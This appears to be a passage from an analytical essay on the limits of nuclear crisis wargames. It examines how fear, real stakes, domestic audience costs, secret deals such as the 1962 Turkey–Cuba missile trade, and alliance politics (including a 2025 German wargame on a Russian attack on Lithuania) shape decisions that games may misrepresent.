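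Fear of a mistaken war can also outweigh fear of an attack. In September 1983 a Soviet warning centre reported American missiles on their way, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, treated the report as a false alarm. According to Deccan Herald, he did so because he feared fighting a nuclear war under false pretences more than failing to retaliate. Petrov also gave a less emotional reason, that a real first strike would have involved many more missiles than the handful on his screen.

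### Experiments with real stakes

Economists have measured how people's choices change when the money is real. Charles Holt and Susan Laury (2002) offered participants ten choices between a safer and a riskier gamble. With low stakes, people chose the safer gamble about five times out of ten. They then multiplied the prizes by 90, so that the safer gamble paid $180 or $144 and the riskier one $346.50 or $9. People chose the safer gamble 5.3 times on average when these large prizes were imaginary and 7.2 times when they were real.

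An experiment by Holt and Laury is the best laboratory support for the idea that wargame players are too bold. People behaved much the same with high imaginary stakes as with low ones, and became more cautious only when the high stakes were real money. Glenn Harrison and colleagues objected that everyone had faced the imaginary prizes before the real ones, so practice might explain part of the change. Holt and Laury repeated the experiment without that order and again found that caution grew with real prizes but not with imaginary ones. However, only 18 people faced the largest prizes, and none of them could lose money, since the smallest payoff was $9.

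In one study of moral choices, however, real stakes made people readier to hurt someone, because the money was real as well as the pain. Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012) asked people whether they would let a stranger receive electric shocks in return for money. In the imaginary version, 64% said they would never do it for any sum. In the real version, with up to £20 at stake, 96% did it at least once.

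Dries Bostyn and colleagues (2018) tested a version of the trolley problem, the puzzle about killing one to save several. Participants saw two cages and believed that a painful shock would hit five mice unless they pressed a button to divert it to a single mouse. (No mouse was shocked.) Of those who faced the cages, 84% pressed the button, compared with 66% who said they would when the situation was only described to them. Consequences that seemed real made people more willing to harm one animal to spare five, although a critic of wargames might expect them to make people hesitate. This choice resembles the reasoning behind a limited strike to prevent a larger one.

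In these experiments the real version differed from the imaginary one by 18 to 60 percentage points, or by about two choices in ten. Differences that large would make it impossible to read a rate of nuclear use directly from a game. The direction of the difference depended on what had become real. None of the participants was in danger, so the experiments measure the effect of real consequences more than the effect of fear.

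*Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems* (Renshon, Lee and Tingley, 2017) measures emotion more directly. It studies the commitment problem, one of the standard explanations of war. This problem can arise when a country faces a rival that is growing stronger. The rival offers a fair deal today, but nothing will stop it from demanding more once it has the power. The country may therefore prefer to fight now, even though both sides would be better off keeping to the deal.

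In two laboratory experiments, Renshon and colleagues had people bargain while the balance of power changed, and measured their emotional arousal through skin conductance, which rises with sweat. Participants rejected offers when they expected their opponent to become stronger, as the theory of commitment problems predicts. But when the shift in power was large, arousal interfered with their ability to think ahead and reason back to the present. The researchers suggest that emotionally aroused people are therefore less prone to commitment problems.

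If this carries over to leaders, calm players will start too many preventive wars, which are fought to stop a rival from becoming stronger. But the aroused bargainers were more peaceful because they were short-sighted, which could be disastrous in a crisis where the danger lies two moves ahead. They were also playing a laboratory bargaining game, where they risked a worse result rather than the ruin of their country.

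Jahedi, Deck and Ariely (2016), in *Arousal and Economic Decision Making*, found that arousing images, compared with neutral ones, had a negligible effect on people's arithmetic, impatience, risk-taking over losses and choice of snack. This is evidence against the view that any excited person decides badly. It is weak evidence about fear, because looking at a picture is very different from being in danger, and the excitement was unrelated to the decisions that followed.

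Some psychologists doubt that results like these should inform nuclear policy. In the Deccan Herald's report, Baruch Fischhoff of Carnegie Mellon University rejects the step from laboratory games to "advice on the fate of the world", and Paul Slovic of the University of Oregon says researchers must keep going back and forth between their studies and events outside the laboratory. The experiments can show that an effect exists, and in which direction, under known conditions, but nobody has a formula for estimating the effect of fearing the loss of Chicago from the effect of fearing an electric shock.

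### A nuclear launch in virtual reality

Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of IFSH, a peace research institute at the University of Hamburg, simulated the nuclear decision more closely. In The Nuclear Biscuit, participants wear a virtual-reality headset and play a US president who learns that nuclear missiles are approaching. According to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*, they have 15 minutes to respond and must choose among strikes that would kill between 5 and 45 million people. Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security lists Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington as participants between September and December 2021.

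In a Guardian report reproduced in ISPR's *15 minutes to save the world*, Kütt says that the great majority of participants chose one of the three retaliatory strikes on offer, that most picked an "escalatory option" and that very few declined to respond. Weiner adds that people wanted more information but felt under pressure to decide without it. In a summary published by the Program on Science and Global Security, the researchers write that the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide rationally in this position.

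That could be the effect of stress, but the list of options may explain much of it. According to Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, many people choose not to launch when "no launch" is an explicit option, while most choose some form of retaliation when it isn't. A participant given three strike options might therefore pick one even when calm. To isolate the effect of stress, researchers would have to give calm people the same information and strike options, then compare their answers with those of participants wearing the headset.

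Many calm people also approve of using nuclear weapons. In a 2017 survey described in Scientific American, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about an imaginary war with Iran. About 56% approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians to save 20,000 American troops, and about 48% still approved when the strike would kill two million. The respondents were under no pressure, so the survey shows that high approval doesn't require fear, although the scenario differs from The Nuclear Biscuit because nobody was attacking the United States with nuclear weapons.

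Virtual reality probably brings people closer to a president's state of mind than a questionnaire can. Participants hear alarms, deal with insistent advisers and watch the time run out. But they can take off the headset, and they know that nobody will die whichever button they press. The *Nuclear Biscuit* study may be most useful for the fourth kind of prediction, about how leaders reason, because Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited transcripts of the sessions and the interviews that followed. Researchers can use these to check which questions participants asked before choosing and which they forgot.

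### Fear in the combat model

Fear may also be missing from the computer model that a white cell uses to decide who won a battle, a part of the wargame that players rarely see. The model may have soldiers fight until they are killed, but real soldiers freeze, hide, surrender or run away, and most battles end long before one side is dead.

For *Will to Fight* (2018), Ben Connable and colleagues at RAND added a simple psychological model to an existing US Army simulation of infantry combat. With the model, simulated soldiers under stress might hesitate or flee, depending on their training, morale and other traits. The team ran the simulated fights with and without the model and found that including it always changed the results, sometimes a great deal.

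These tests show that fear changes the simulation's results. They can't show how much fear matters in war, because the researchers had to choose how strongly stress would affect each simulated soldier, and a different choice would have produced a different result. The tests had no human players, and nobody was in danger. Whether a model overrates or underrates a side also depends on whose courage the designer misjudges. A model without fear will overrate troops who are close to collapse, whereas analysts in 2022 underrated Ukraine's will to fight.

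This kind of error can damage a crisis game more than it first appears to. If the white cell announces that an army has held its ground when real troops would have fled, the players leading that side have no reason to consider nuclear weapons as a way to avoid defeat. Even if they reason exactly as real leaders would, they are responding to a battle that would have gone differently.

### Can absorption in a game stand in for danger?

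People who run wargames reply that players do feel something. The best evidence is Emery's archival history, *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, which compares the two games that RAND's divisions built in the mid-1950s.

In the mathematicians' version, a few players jointly managed nineteen countries as sets of numbers. They could see one another's boards, and a table set out in advance the damage a hydrogen-bomb attack would do. The heaviest attack destroyed 60% of a country's capital, 40% of its population and 30% of its forces. Players used these weapons readily. In one round the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, representing the Middle East, then occupied both countries.

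The social scientists ran their own version four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Specialists played governments, and three senior diplomats joined the last round. Players could attempt any move the referees found plausible. A separate group introduced events beyond any government's control, such as a famine or the death of a leader. Players did not use nuclear weapons in any of the four rounds. W. Phillips Davison, a RAND social scientist, recalled that players acquired "a sense of crushing responsibility" and that people who had called for bold policies in print became cautious when they had to make the decisions themselves.

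Emery argues that realism engaged the players' emotions, and through them their moral intuitions, which held them back. That is plausible, but he acknowledges that it isn't certain why the mathematicians' players were so quick to use the bomb. The games differed in almost everything, including the players, the rules, the pace and how much each side could see. The social scientists' players also had far more options short of war, and they spent much of their time in discussion. With so few rounds of each game, any of these differences could explain the result. Most of the praise for the social scientists' game comes from its designers, who were competing with the mathematicians for influence at RAND.

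A later set of games at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used the social scientists' design, and this time the players were asked how they felt. Of the 77 who answered, 64.9% reported "extreme" or "intense" emotional involvement. Lincoln Bloomfield, who ran the games, compared leaving one to waking from a vivid dream. So absorption is fairly common, at least among players who answer such questionnaires.

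But absorbed players don't always hold back. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Nuclear War Games* gives the New York Times's account of the 1983 game Proud Prophet, which began with a Soviet chemical and biological attack in Germany. NATO answered with small nuclear weapons that were supposed to keep the war limited. The Soviet side escalated slightly, NATO responded, and the exchange escalated out of control. By the time London, Paris and every large German city had been destroyed, the players "had bought in and grown genuinely angry", and neither side would consider surrender.

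Players took both games seriously, yet they held back in one and kept escalating in the other, which may be because they felt different emotions. Davison's players felt responsible for a catastrophe that they could still prevent. The players in 1983 had already lost their cities and were angry about it, and anger makes people accept more risk. Pauly and McDermott would expect something similar from real leaders, since they doubt that a government could use a few nuclear weapons and then persuade its enemy to stop. If that is right, being absorbed in a game may restrain players before the first nuclear explosion but push them to escalate after it. The evidence is weak, because it comes from only two games that differed in many other ways, but a designer could test the idea by starting some teams just before the first nuclear use and others just after it.

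FeldmanHall's group ran a more controlled test of whether immersion can replace real stakes. In a second study, they kept the choice about electric shocks imaginary but varied how fully they described it, including what the participant stood to gain. The more detail people were given, the closer their answers came to what others had done when the money and the shocks were real. This supports the view that a rich scenario predicts behaviour better than a bare one. But the extra detail worked by making the situation clearer, and the real choice involved no fear for it to reproduce.

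Players in a conference room can feel responsibility, rivalry and anger, because these depend on other people and on caring about the result. They won't fear for their lives, because no sane player will believe the game could kill them, however detailed it is. Pauly and McDermott note that people get a physical rush from winning even a verbal fight. A wargame can therefore keep the pleasure of winning and the anger at losing while removing the terror of being killed. This is a reason to expect games to overstate escalation, if that terror would have restrained the real leaders.

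### The direction of the error

That condition is most likely to hold early in a crisis between two countries that can each retaliate after any attack. A leader then gains little by striking first and can still back down. Fear of the consequences encourages restraint in this situation, so players who don't feel it will probably take too many risks. Kennedy's behaviour and the Holt and Laury experiment both support this, though neither is strong evidence about a modern nuclear crisis. No study supports an estimate of how much less often players would use nuclear weapons if they were truly afraid.

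Nobody knows whether fear would make leaders more or less likely to strike first when they believe that an attack is imminent and that their own weapons may not survive it. Fear would increase their estimate of the danger, which favours striking first, but also their dread of the war that would follow. Stress might lead them to seize on the first option they hear, so the outcome could depend on whether an adviser began with a strike or a delay. The effect of fear after the first use of nuclear weapons is also unknown, because fear and the desire for revenge would both be at their strongest and nobody has seen leaders in that state.

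Leaders also differ. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) finds no general human approach to nuclear weapons and concludes that choices depend heavily on context and personal quirks. In an RJISSF discussion of Pauly and McDermott's article, a reviewer concludes that analysts should scrutinise the particular leaders involved. Fear could restrain most leaders and still make nuclear war more likely overall. Suppose calm leaders would each use nuclear weapons in 5% of crises. If fear cut that to 1% for nine leaders in ten but raised it to 60% for the tenth, the average would rise to 6.9%. A game with calm players would miss both the majority's added caution and the tenth leader's panic.

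When designers use a game to compare two versions of a crisis, the errors from leaving out fear are least likely to cancel if the difference between the versions makes striking first more tempting. A missile that threatens the enemy's arsenal could do that, as could a deadline that leaves ten minutes to decide. Designers often want to study such differences.

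## What changes when no voters, legislature or political rivals are watching?

A president who backs down may lose the next election, while a wargame player only has to explain the decision in a debrief. Political scientists have a more precise theory of this domestic pressure than psychologists have of fear, and they have tested it on thousands of survey respondents. Like fear, domestic pressure can push a leader towards war or away from it.

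### How a threat can trap the leader who makes it

The theory comes from *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994), which treats a crisis as a contest of endurance. Each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who makes a threat and then backs down suffers political damage at home, which Fearon calls audience costs. The damage grows as the public confrontation goes on.

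*The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) describes two effects of audience costs in Fearon's argument. They make a threat more believable, because a leader who didn't mean to fight would hesitate to risk public humiliation. They can also trap a leader into fighting over something that wasn't worth a war when the crisis began. If only one side is trapped, the other has a reason to give way, but if both are trapped before either realises it, war can follow.

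Suppose a leader has publicly threatened to fight over an island. She values it at 100, has a 0.4 chance of winning it in a war, and puts the cost of the war at 60. Fighting is then worth 0.4 × 100 − 60 = −20 to her. What she does depends on the politics at home:

| Politics at home | Value of fighting | Value of backing down | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audience | −20 | 0 | Back down |
| Audience cost of 30 | −20 | −30 | Fight |
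| Audience cost of 30, and an unpopular war that costs her a further 30 | −50 | −30 | Back down |

More generally, let *p* be the chance of winning, *V* the value of the prize, *c* the cost of the war, *w* the extra political cost of fighting an unpopular war and *a* the audience cost. The leader fights when

*pV* − *c* − *w* > −*a*, or *a* − *w* > *c* − *pV*.

Here *c* − *pV* is 20, so domestic politics causes a war only if the penalty for retreating exceeds the penalty for fighting by more than 20.

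In a game without voters, both penalties are zero and the player backs down. That prediction is right in the third case but too peaceful in the second. The game can also wrongly predict war. If the chance of winning were 0.7, fighting would be worth 10 to the player, who would go to war. But a real leader whose voters opposed the war and would forgive a retreat would value fighting at −20 and back down.

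The example ignores the other government, which may give up the island if it knows that retreat would do the leader too much political harm. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) includes this reaction in a model of repeated disputes. It estimates audience costs for 125 countries by finding the values that best fit the record of real disputes. In the model, a country with higher audience costs starts more disputes, because it expects to stand firm and its opponent to back down. Yet larger audience costs would also mean more peace worldwide. The estimates depend on the model's assumptions, since nobody can observe audience costs directly.

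If this is right, leaving out voters also changes how players treat each other's threats. A team that knows its opponents have nothing to lose by bluffing may ignore their threats, and the opponents may then use force to show that they were serious.

### How voters judge a leader in surveys

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) provided the first direct evidence of audience costs. Tomz asked 1,127 American adults about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. Some read that the US president stayed out, while others read that the president threatened force but didn't use it when the invasion continued. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher for the president who made the empty threat. The penalty grew when the president escalated further before retreating, and was especially clear among politically active people.

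Those 16 points can't simply replace the audience cost in the formula, because a president might care about them a great deal a month before an election and hardly at all in a final term. They also measure only the penalty for backing down. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, object that Tomz didn't compare it with the political penalty for going to war. They ran two large survey experiments that measured presidential approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war. A designer needs to measure both penalties, because the leader in the worked example chooses according to the difference between them.

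Another difficulty is that one of Tomz's presidents kept quiet and stayed out, while the other made a threat and then broke it, so the two differed in more than one way. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, point out that some voters may have disliked the threat itself. They separate this belligerence cost from the inconsistency cost, the penalty for saying one thing and doing another. Their experiment suggests that earlier studies may overstate how much people care about inconsistency, and that the penalty varies considerably with the leader's constituency.

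A belligerence cost discourages a leader from making a threat, while an inconsistency cost makes it harder to back down after making one. A game without voters would therefore have too many threats and too many retreats from them. Whether it had too many wars would depend on which error was larger.

Nomikos and Sambanis (2019), in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?*, attribute most of the measured penalty for empty threats to the impression that the leader is incompetent. Respondents wanted the invasion stopped, and the president who made an empty threat had failed to stop it. If voters mainly punish failure, leaving them out of a wargame matters less than Fearon's theory implies, because most players already want to succeed, even though they won't lose office if they fail.

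Voters may also forgive a leader who breaks a promise to stay out of a war more readily than one who backs out of a threat. In 2015 Levy and colleagues reported that a president lost support for doing either. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), a preprint that repeated their experiment, again found a penalty for backing out but none for going in. If the newer result is correct, concern for consistency pushes leaders into wars more than it keeps them out.

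These surveys mostly describe Americans, but the results aren't unique to them. In *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2025) repeated four well-known experiments, including one on audience costs, in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, and the results held up well across the seven countries. But all seven are democracies, so the study can't show how the public would react in China or Russia.

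The opponent's language can change what voters will accept. McManus's *Aggressive Rhetoric and Effective Coercion* reviews an experiment on Americans by Matthew Gottfried and Robert Trager. When the adversary spoke more aggressively, more respondents approved of a successful war, and fewer approved of a peaceful deal that gave the United States less than half of the disputed territory. In a wargame, an insulting message from the other team may annoy the players, but it doesn't make a compromise politically harder for them unless the designer has built that effect into the game.

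### Evidence from real crises

Snyder and Borghard doubt that audience costs in Fearon's narrow sense have had much influence on real crises. They looked for such costs in crises since 1945, choosing cases where the theory should have held easily, and found hardly any. They suspect that surveys exaggerate the effect by drawing attention to a broken threat that news coverage may not highlight.

Leaders usually avoid making threats they can't back out of. On 4 September 1962 Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues" would arise if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba, but he didn't say what he would do. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, later pointed out that a promise to act left several kinds of action open. A leader can also justify backing down by saying that circumstances have changed. The Reagan administration withdrew a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the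 Soviet Union wasn't sending it fighter aircraft after all.

Voters also seem to care more about what happens than about whether a leader keeps his word. During the Iran hostage crisis, Jimmy Carter lost support, but Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints that his actions didn't match his threats. In April 1980, before he issued his ultimatum, 71% of Americans already agreed that the crisis made the country look weak and helpless. That December, 52% said the hostages' lives mattered more than the nation's honour.

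The historian Marc Trachtenberg (2012) reached a similar conclusion after studying a dozen crises between great powers. He found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial part in any of them, and doubted that Khrushchev took American domestic politics seriously in 1962. Snyder and Borghard report that Khrushchev consulted no experts on the United States before sending the missiles. Khrushchev expected Kennedy to keep quiet about them until after the November congressional elections, so he did think about American politics, but not in the way Fearon's theory requires.

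Defenders of the theory reply that audience costs are hardest to see where they are strongest. If retreating would end a leader's career, a careful leader won't bluff, so historians will find few bluffs followed by punishment. This is a fair objection to counting cases, but Snyder and Borghard also traced what leaders and their opponents thought at the time. An opponent who gave way because of audience costs should have left some sign of thinking about them.

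Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, tested whether people in a threatened country expect a foreign leader to lose approval at home if he doesn't carry out his threat. In October 2025 they asked 1,404 Americans about a country that objected to a US military base in a neighbouring state. Some participants read that the country's leader had threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, and others read that he had made no threat. The empty threat reduced the share who thought the leader's own people would approve of him by 28.6 percentage points. The drop was 27.1 points when the country was a democracy and 30.0 when it was a dictatorship, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

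This result weakens the claim that opponents can't understand audience costs, and it doesn't support the idea that democracies have an advantage. It also doesn't show that Khrushchev understood them, because the participants were asked directly about the other country's public, and a leader in a crisis might never consider that question. A team in a wargame may not consider it either, because a team busy with troop movements has little reason to wonder how its opponents would explain a retreat to their own public.

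The historical objections are mostly about broken threats, but the case against games without voters doesn't depend on those, because voters may simply want their leader to be tough. Even before Americans learned of the Soviet missiles, 70% wanted stronger measures against Cuba, though not war. On 16 October McNamara called the missiles primarily a domestic political problem. Two days later Douglas Dillon, the Treasury secretary, asked in a note whether letting the Soviet Union finish the bases would give the Republicans the House of Representatives. After Kennedy announced the quarantine, his brother Robert told him he would have been impeached if he hadn't acted, and Kennedy agreed.

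A game that left all this out could miss why doing nothing was so unattractive to Kennedy, even if no voter cared about the exact words of his warning. In the formula, *a* would then be the damage from looking weak, which a leader could suffer without having threatened anybody.

Domestic opinion has also restrained a president over nuclear weapons. In 1955, as Communist China shelled islands held by the government on Taiwan, Dwight Eisenhower said the United States would use tactical atomic weapons to defend them just as it would use a bullet. He softened his position after protests at home and abroad. In March he told his advisers that a war over the islands would be undesirable because allies wouldn't support it and American opinion would be divided. He then offered the Taiwanese leader, Chiang Kai-shek, a plan to withdraw his forces from the islands.

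But voters sometimes support nuclear use. In the 2017 survey on Iran, a majority approved of a nuclear strike to save American troops. A designer therefore can't assume that adding public opinion will make a nuclear crisis game more peaceful. The effect depends on the scenario and on whether the public is imagining the enemy's losses or its own.

### The secret missile trade of 1962

The settlement of the Cuban missile crisis included a move that was needed only because leaders have audiences. On 27 October 1962, Khrushchev publicly offered to withdraw his missiles from Cuba if the United States withdrew its own from Turkey. Kennedy was willing, and the missiles in Turkey were obsolete, but accepting in public would have made him look as if he had sold out an ally under threat.

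That evening Attorney General Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and told him that the missiles would leave Turkey within four or five months, as long as Moscow kept the promise secret. Khrushchev announced the next day that he was withdrawing the Soviet missiles from Cuba. In public he received only a US pledge not to invade the island.

When Dobrynin brought a letter that put the trade in writing, Robert Kennedy returned it. According to Dobrynin's cable to Moscow, Kennedy said such a document could do irreparable harm to his political career if it came out. The administration told Congress there had been no deal, and it didn't tell most of its allies about the trade. The president's approval rating rose from 60% to 76%, so Americans were rewarding him for a settlement whose full terms they didn't know. In 1989 Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy's speechwriter,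 admitted he had edited Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis to hide the agreement.

The worked example shows why secrecy was valuable. Suppose the leader with an audience cost of 30 can make a trade worth 5 to her before that cost is counted. If the trade is public, it is worth 5 − 30 = −25, which is worse than fighting at −20. If it is secret, with a one-in-five chance of a leak, it is worth 5 − 0.2 × 30 = −1, which is better than either fighting or backing down. Without an audience, the trade is worth 5 whether or not anyone knows about it.

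Players in a game with no voters or allies might well think of trading the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba. But they would have no reason to hide the trade, and the compromise would look easier than it was for Kennedy. An escalation ladder wouldn't help them think of keeping it secret, because the public and secret trades involve the same missiles and differ only in who knows about them.

It isn't clear which audience mattered most. Snyder and Borghard think President Kennedy mainly wanted to avoid looking like an unreliable protector to his allies. On 27 October McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, spoke of "two different audiences", the Soviets and the NATO allies, and didn't mention voters. Robert Kennedy's refusal to accept the letter suggests politics at home mattered too.

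The trade may also have been less politically damaging than its secrecy suggests. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, disclosed in 1987 that Kennedy had prepared a way for the United Nations to propose the trade publicly if the secret offer failed. If Rusk remembered correctly, Kennedy might have accepted a public trade rather than go to war. Khrushchev's assistant Oleg Troyanovsky recalled that nobody in Moscow realised that publicising the Turkish part of the deal would make things harder for the White House.

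### Voters, Congress and the press in human games

Designers have tried to put domestic political pressure into games played by people. Most simply, the white cell sends the players a headline, an opinion poll or a message from congressional leaders. This reminds them of voters, but they can ignore it without consequence. It may also create a demand effect, since players can infer from a headline condemning weakness what the designer expects. Some AI players receive a written leader profile, and a sentence in it about domestic rivals has the same drawbacks.

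Harold Guetzkow and colleagues at Northwestern University went further in the late 1950s with the Inter-Nation Simulation. Each country's leaders needed the support of imaginary groups called "validators" to stay in office. Formulas calculated the validators' satisfaction from living standards and national security, and leaders became more likely to lose office when it was low. Players therefore had to consider how spending on missiles would affect their support. Some versions also included a player who led the opposition and wanted to take over.

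Researchers would have to run the same crisis with and without such a rule to show that it changed anybody's foreign policy. Richard Brody's well-known experiment with the simulation, published in 1963, compared the world before and after nuclear weapons spread to more countries, and wasn't designed to measure the effect of the validators.

Laboratory negotiations are a closer comparison. In 1979 the psychologists Peter Carnevale and Dean Pruitt and a colleague had people bargain on behalf of a constituent, who watched some of the negotiations but not others. Negotiators who were watched were more combative and reached deals that gave the two sides less in total. This supports the idea that an audience can make compromise harder, but the stakes were trivial, and constituents who wanted peace might have had the opposite effect.

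A team playing Congress or the press can ask an awkward question or expose a secret, which a formula can't do. *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs* (Slantchev, 2006) argues that citizens need help judging whether a policy is good. The opposition may provide it but has political reasons to mislead them, and the media may be inaccurate or biased. *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* (Potter and Baum, 2010) adds that audience costs require a free press, because voters otherwise can't reliably learn whether a foreign policy succeeded. A game in which the public instantly knows everything would therefore exaggerate the pressure on leaders and rule out a secret trade.

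The designer must also decide how much weight to give political support. In the worked example, an audience cost of 15 leads to retreat and one of 25 leads to war. If players receive an approval score, its weight could determine the outcome before play begins, and nobody knows the correct weight for a nuclear crisis. A sensible designer would run the game at several weights and report where the decision changes. A result that holds at all of them deserves more confidence than one that depends on a particular weight.

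### The player's own reputation

Although an imaginary president's career ends with the game, players do have one real audience, the people who will remember how they behaved. A colonel who plays a president may worry about what a general in the room thinks of him. A former diplomat may want an invitation to the next game.

Players and the leaders they portray answer to different people, who may want opposite things. When a colonel plays a president, the president's voters may demand retaliation while the colonel's superiors admire restraint, or the reverse. Players in some Cold War games gave "reputation" as a reason for holding back, but they could have meant their country's, the leader's or their own.

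In November 1983 ABC's news programme *Nightline* broadcast *The Crisis Game*, in which former officials handled an imaginary confrontation with the Soviet Union over Iran. Edmund Muskie, a former senator and secretary of state, played the president. He had no election to lose in the game, but millions of Americans could watch him decide, and they were judging Muskie himself rather than the president he was playing. That kind of audience might make a player act more cautiously or more dramatically than in a closed room.

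The negotiators who were watched in Carnevale and Pruitt's study faced a similar mixture of pressures, because their constituent was a real person who could think badly of them. A wargame designer could separate the two pressures by varying them independently. Some teams would play under their own names and others anonymously, and half the teams in each group would face simulated voters who could remove the leader. If anonymity changed the players' decisions but the voters made no difference, the players were probably protecting their own reputations.

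## What changes when allies and legal limits are only written into the scenario?

Voters judge a leader's decision afterwards, but allies, parliaments and military lawyers can obstruct it beforehand. A president may need another country's airfields, a vote in the legislature or a general's cooperation before acting. In a two-player game, these people usually appear only as a few lines in the briefing. Players can ignore those lines, whereas a real leader would have to persuade someone.

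### The fears of abandonment and entrapment

The political scientist Glenn Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, described two fears that countries in an alliance face. They fear abandonment, in which an ally fails to help when needed, and entrapment, in which an ally drags them into a war over interests they don't share. Reducing one fear tends to increase the other. A government that promises unconditional support is less likely to lose its ally, but the ally may then take more risks because it expects to be rescued. A firm stand that reassures the ally may also provoke the opponent.

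One of Snyder's examples is the decade before the First World War. In July 1914 Germany feared losing Austria-Hungary, its only dependable ally among the great powers, and promised to support it against Serbia. Within weeks both were at war with Russia, France and Britain. Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder later called this pattern chain-ganging, after prisoners chained together, because one reckless ally can pull the others into war.

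Entrapment may be less common than people fear. Michael Beckley (2015) examined US military disputes from 1948 to 2010 and found only five in which an alliance might have dragged the United States in, and he thought even those were unclear.

Allies can also hold a government back. In the spring of 1954, Eisenhower's administration considered bombing the forces besieging a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. Leaders in Congress wouldn't support this unless other countries, above all Britain, joined in. Britain refused, and the United States stayed out. Historians disagree about whether Eisenhower regretted this or had expected that the conditions wouldn't be met.

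In a two-player version of the 1954 crisis, with an American player and an opponent, Britain's reluctance might appear in the briefing, but the American player could order the air strike anyway. Britain also could not surprise either player by changing its mind, making a separate offer or acting on its own. Payne's study has an "alliance" scenario of this kind, in which only the two rival leaders have players.

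### What Article 5 obliges

In the text of the North Atlantic Treaty that NATO publishes, Article 5 treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all, but each member then takes only "such action as it deems necessary", which may or may not include armed force. The Brennan Center's *NATO’s Article 5 Collective Defense Obligations, Explained* points out that a member could send equipment instead of fighting. This commitment is weaker than a promise to go to war for any NATO member, which is how people often describe Article 5.

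Joint action is harder to arrange, because NATO makes all its decisions by consensus. One government can therefore keep the alliance's commanders and war plans out of a conflict. *NATO's Response to Aggression*, from the Washington research institute CEPA, goes further and takes the words "they agree that" in Article 5 to mean that all the allies vote on whether an armed attack has happened. That reading seems strained, since those words introduce the promise to help an ally that is attacked. The allies did make a joint finding the only time they invoked the article, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But nothing in the text stops one ally from helping another before the rest agree.

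An ally can veto joint NATO action, but not another member's decision to fight. This difference mattered a great deal in a German wargame that made the news in early 2026.

### The fall of Marijampolė

On 1 December 2025 the newspaper Die Welt and the German Wargaming Center, part of the armed forces' university in Hamburg, ran a day-long game about a Russian attack on Lithuania. The game covered three simulated days, set in October 2026 after a ceasefire in Ukraine (Drüten, 2026, *Russia Attacks a NATO Country in a War Game*).

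Sixteen former officials, politicians and experts took part. According to Meduza's *He played Putin and broke NATO in three days* (2026), nine played the German government and three the Kremlin. The other four played the US secretary of state, the Polish prime minister, the NATO secretary general and the president of the European Commission. Nobody played Lithuania. Peter Tauber, a former general secretary of Germany's Christian Democrats, played the chancellor, according to Fakti.bg's *The results are alarming!*. Alexander Gabuev, who directs the Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center in Berlin, played Vladimir Putin.

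The Russian team wanted to split NATO without triggering Article 5. It claimed that Lithuania was cutting off supplies to Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic coast, and sent in two armoured columns as "peacekeepers" for an aid convoy. One came from Belarus and the other from Kaliningrad, and in less than a day they met at Marijampolė, where the main routes between Poland and the Baltic states cross.

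The American player then negotiated with both sides, which a line in a briefing can't do. He didn't demand a Russian withdrawal, rejected new sanctions and refused even to discuss Article 5. On the third day the NATO secretary general suggested using the alliance's regional defence plans without formally invoking the article. The American player was willing to consider that if Europeans supplied all the troops, every ally agreed, and the United States didn't have to fight Russia directly. Both of Snyder's fears are recognisable here. The American was worried about being pulled into another European war, and the Polish and German players were worried about facing Russia without the United States.

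The German team turned back Russian oil tankers, ended the remaining energy trade and began preparing hospitals. Drüten reports that German law would have let its troops fight in Lithuania without a decision on Article 5, and that parliament could have approved this afterwards if the danger was immediate. But the team didn't want to fight alone. Its last decision was to propose a European Union force of up to 5,000 troops to stop the Russians from advancing beyond their corridor. The Polish player mobilised and offered fighter escorts for aid flights if the whole alliance approved.

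No one played Germany's parliament in the game. When the German team wanted to declare a *Spannungsfall*, a constitutional emergency that brings back conscription and needs two-thirds of the votes in the Bundestag, the vote passed. In the real Bundestag elected in 2025, the far-right AfD and the Left party together held slightly more than a third of the seats, enough to block the measure if both voted against it. Joseph Verbovszky, who helped lead the game, said afterwards that the German team had "achieved far more than reality would likely allow".

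### The dispute over what the game proved

Some of the result came from decisions the designers made before play began. ERR News' *German wargame simulating Baltic attack dismissed as 'insulting' and 'nonsense'* (2026) quotes a post on X in which Drüten wrote that they wanted to examine German choices "if NATO were politically paralysed". The American refusal was therefore close to an assumption of the game. The game can show what a German team did after such a refusal, but it isn't evidence that Washington would refuse.

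Baltic officials objected mainly to the treatment of Lithuania. Sven Sakkov, Estonia's ambassador in London, called many such scenarios insulting because they portray front-line countries as "passive objects". The Lithuanian armed forces responded that they would start fighting regardless of what other governments decided about Article 5. LRT's *German wargaming ignores Baltic forces, sees Russia seize Suwalki Gap* (2026) reports that they have more than 20,000 people on active duty and over twice as many in reserve. Accounts of the game put the initial Russian force at 12,000 to 15,000.

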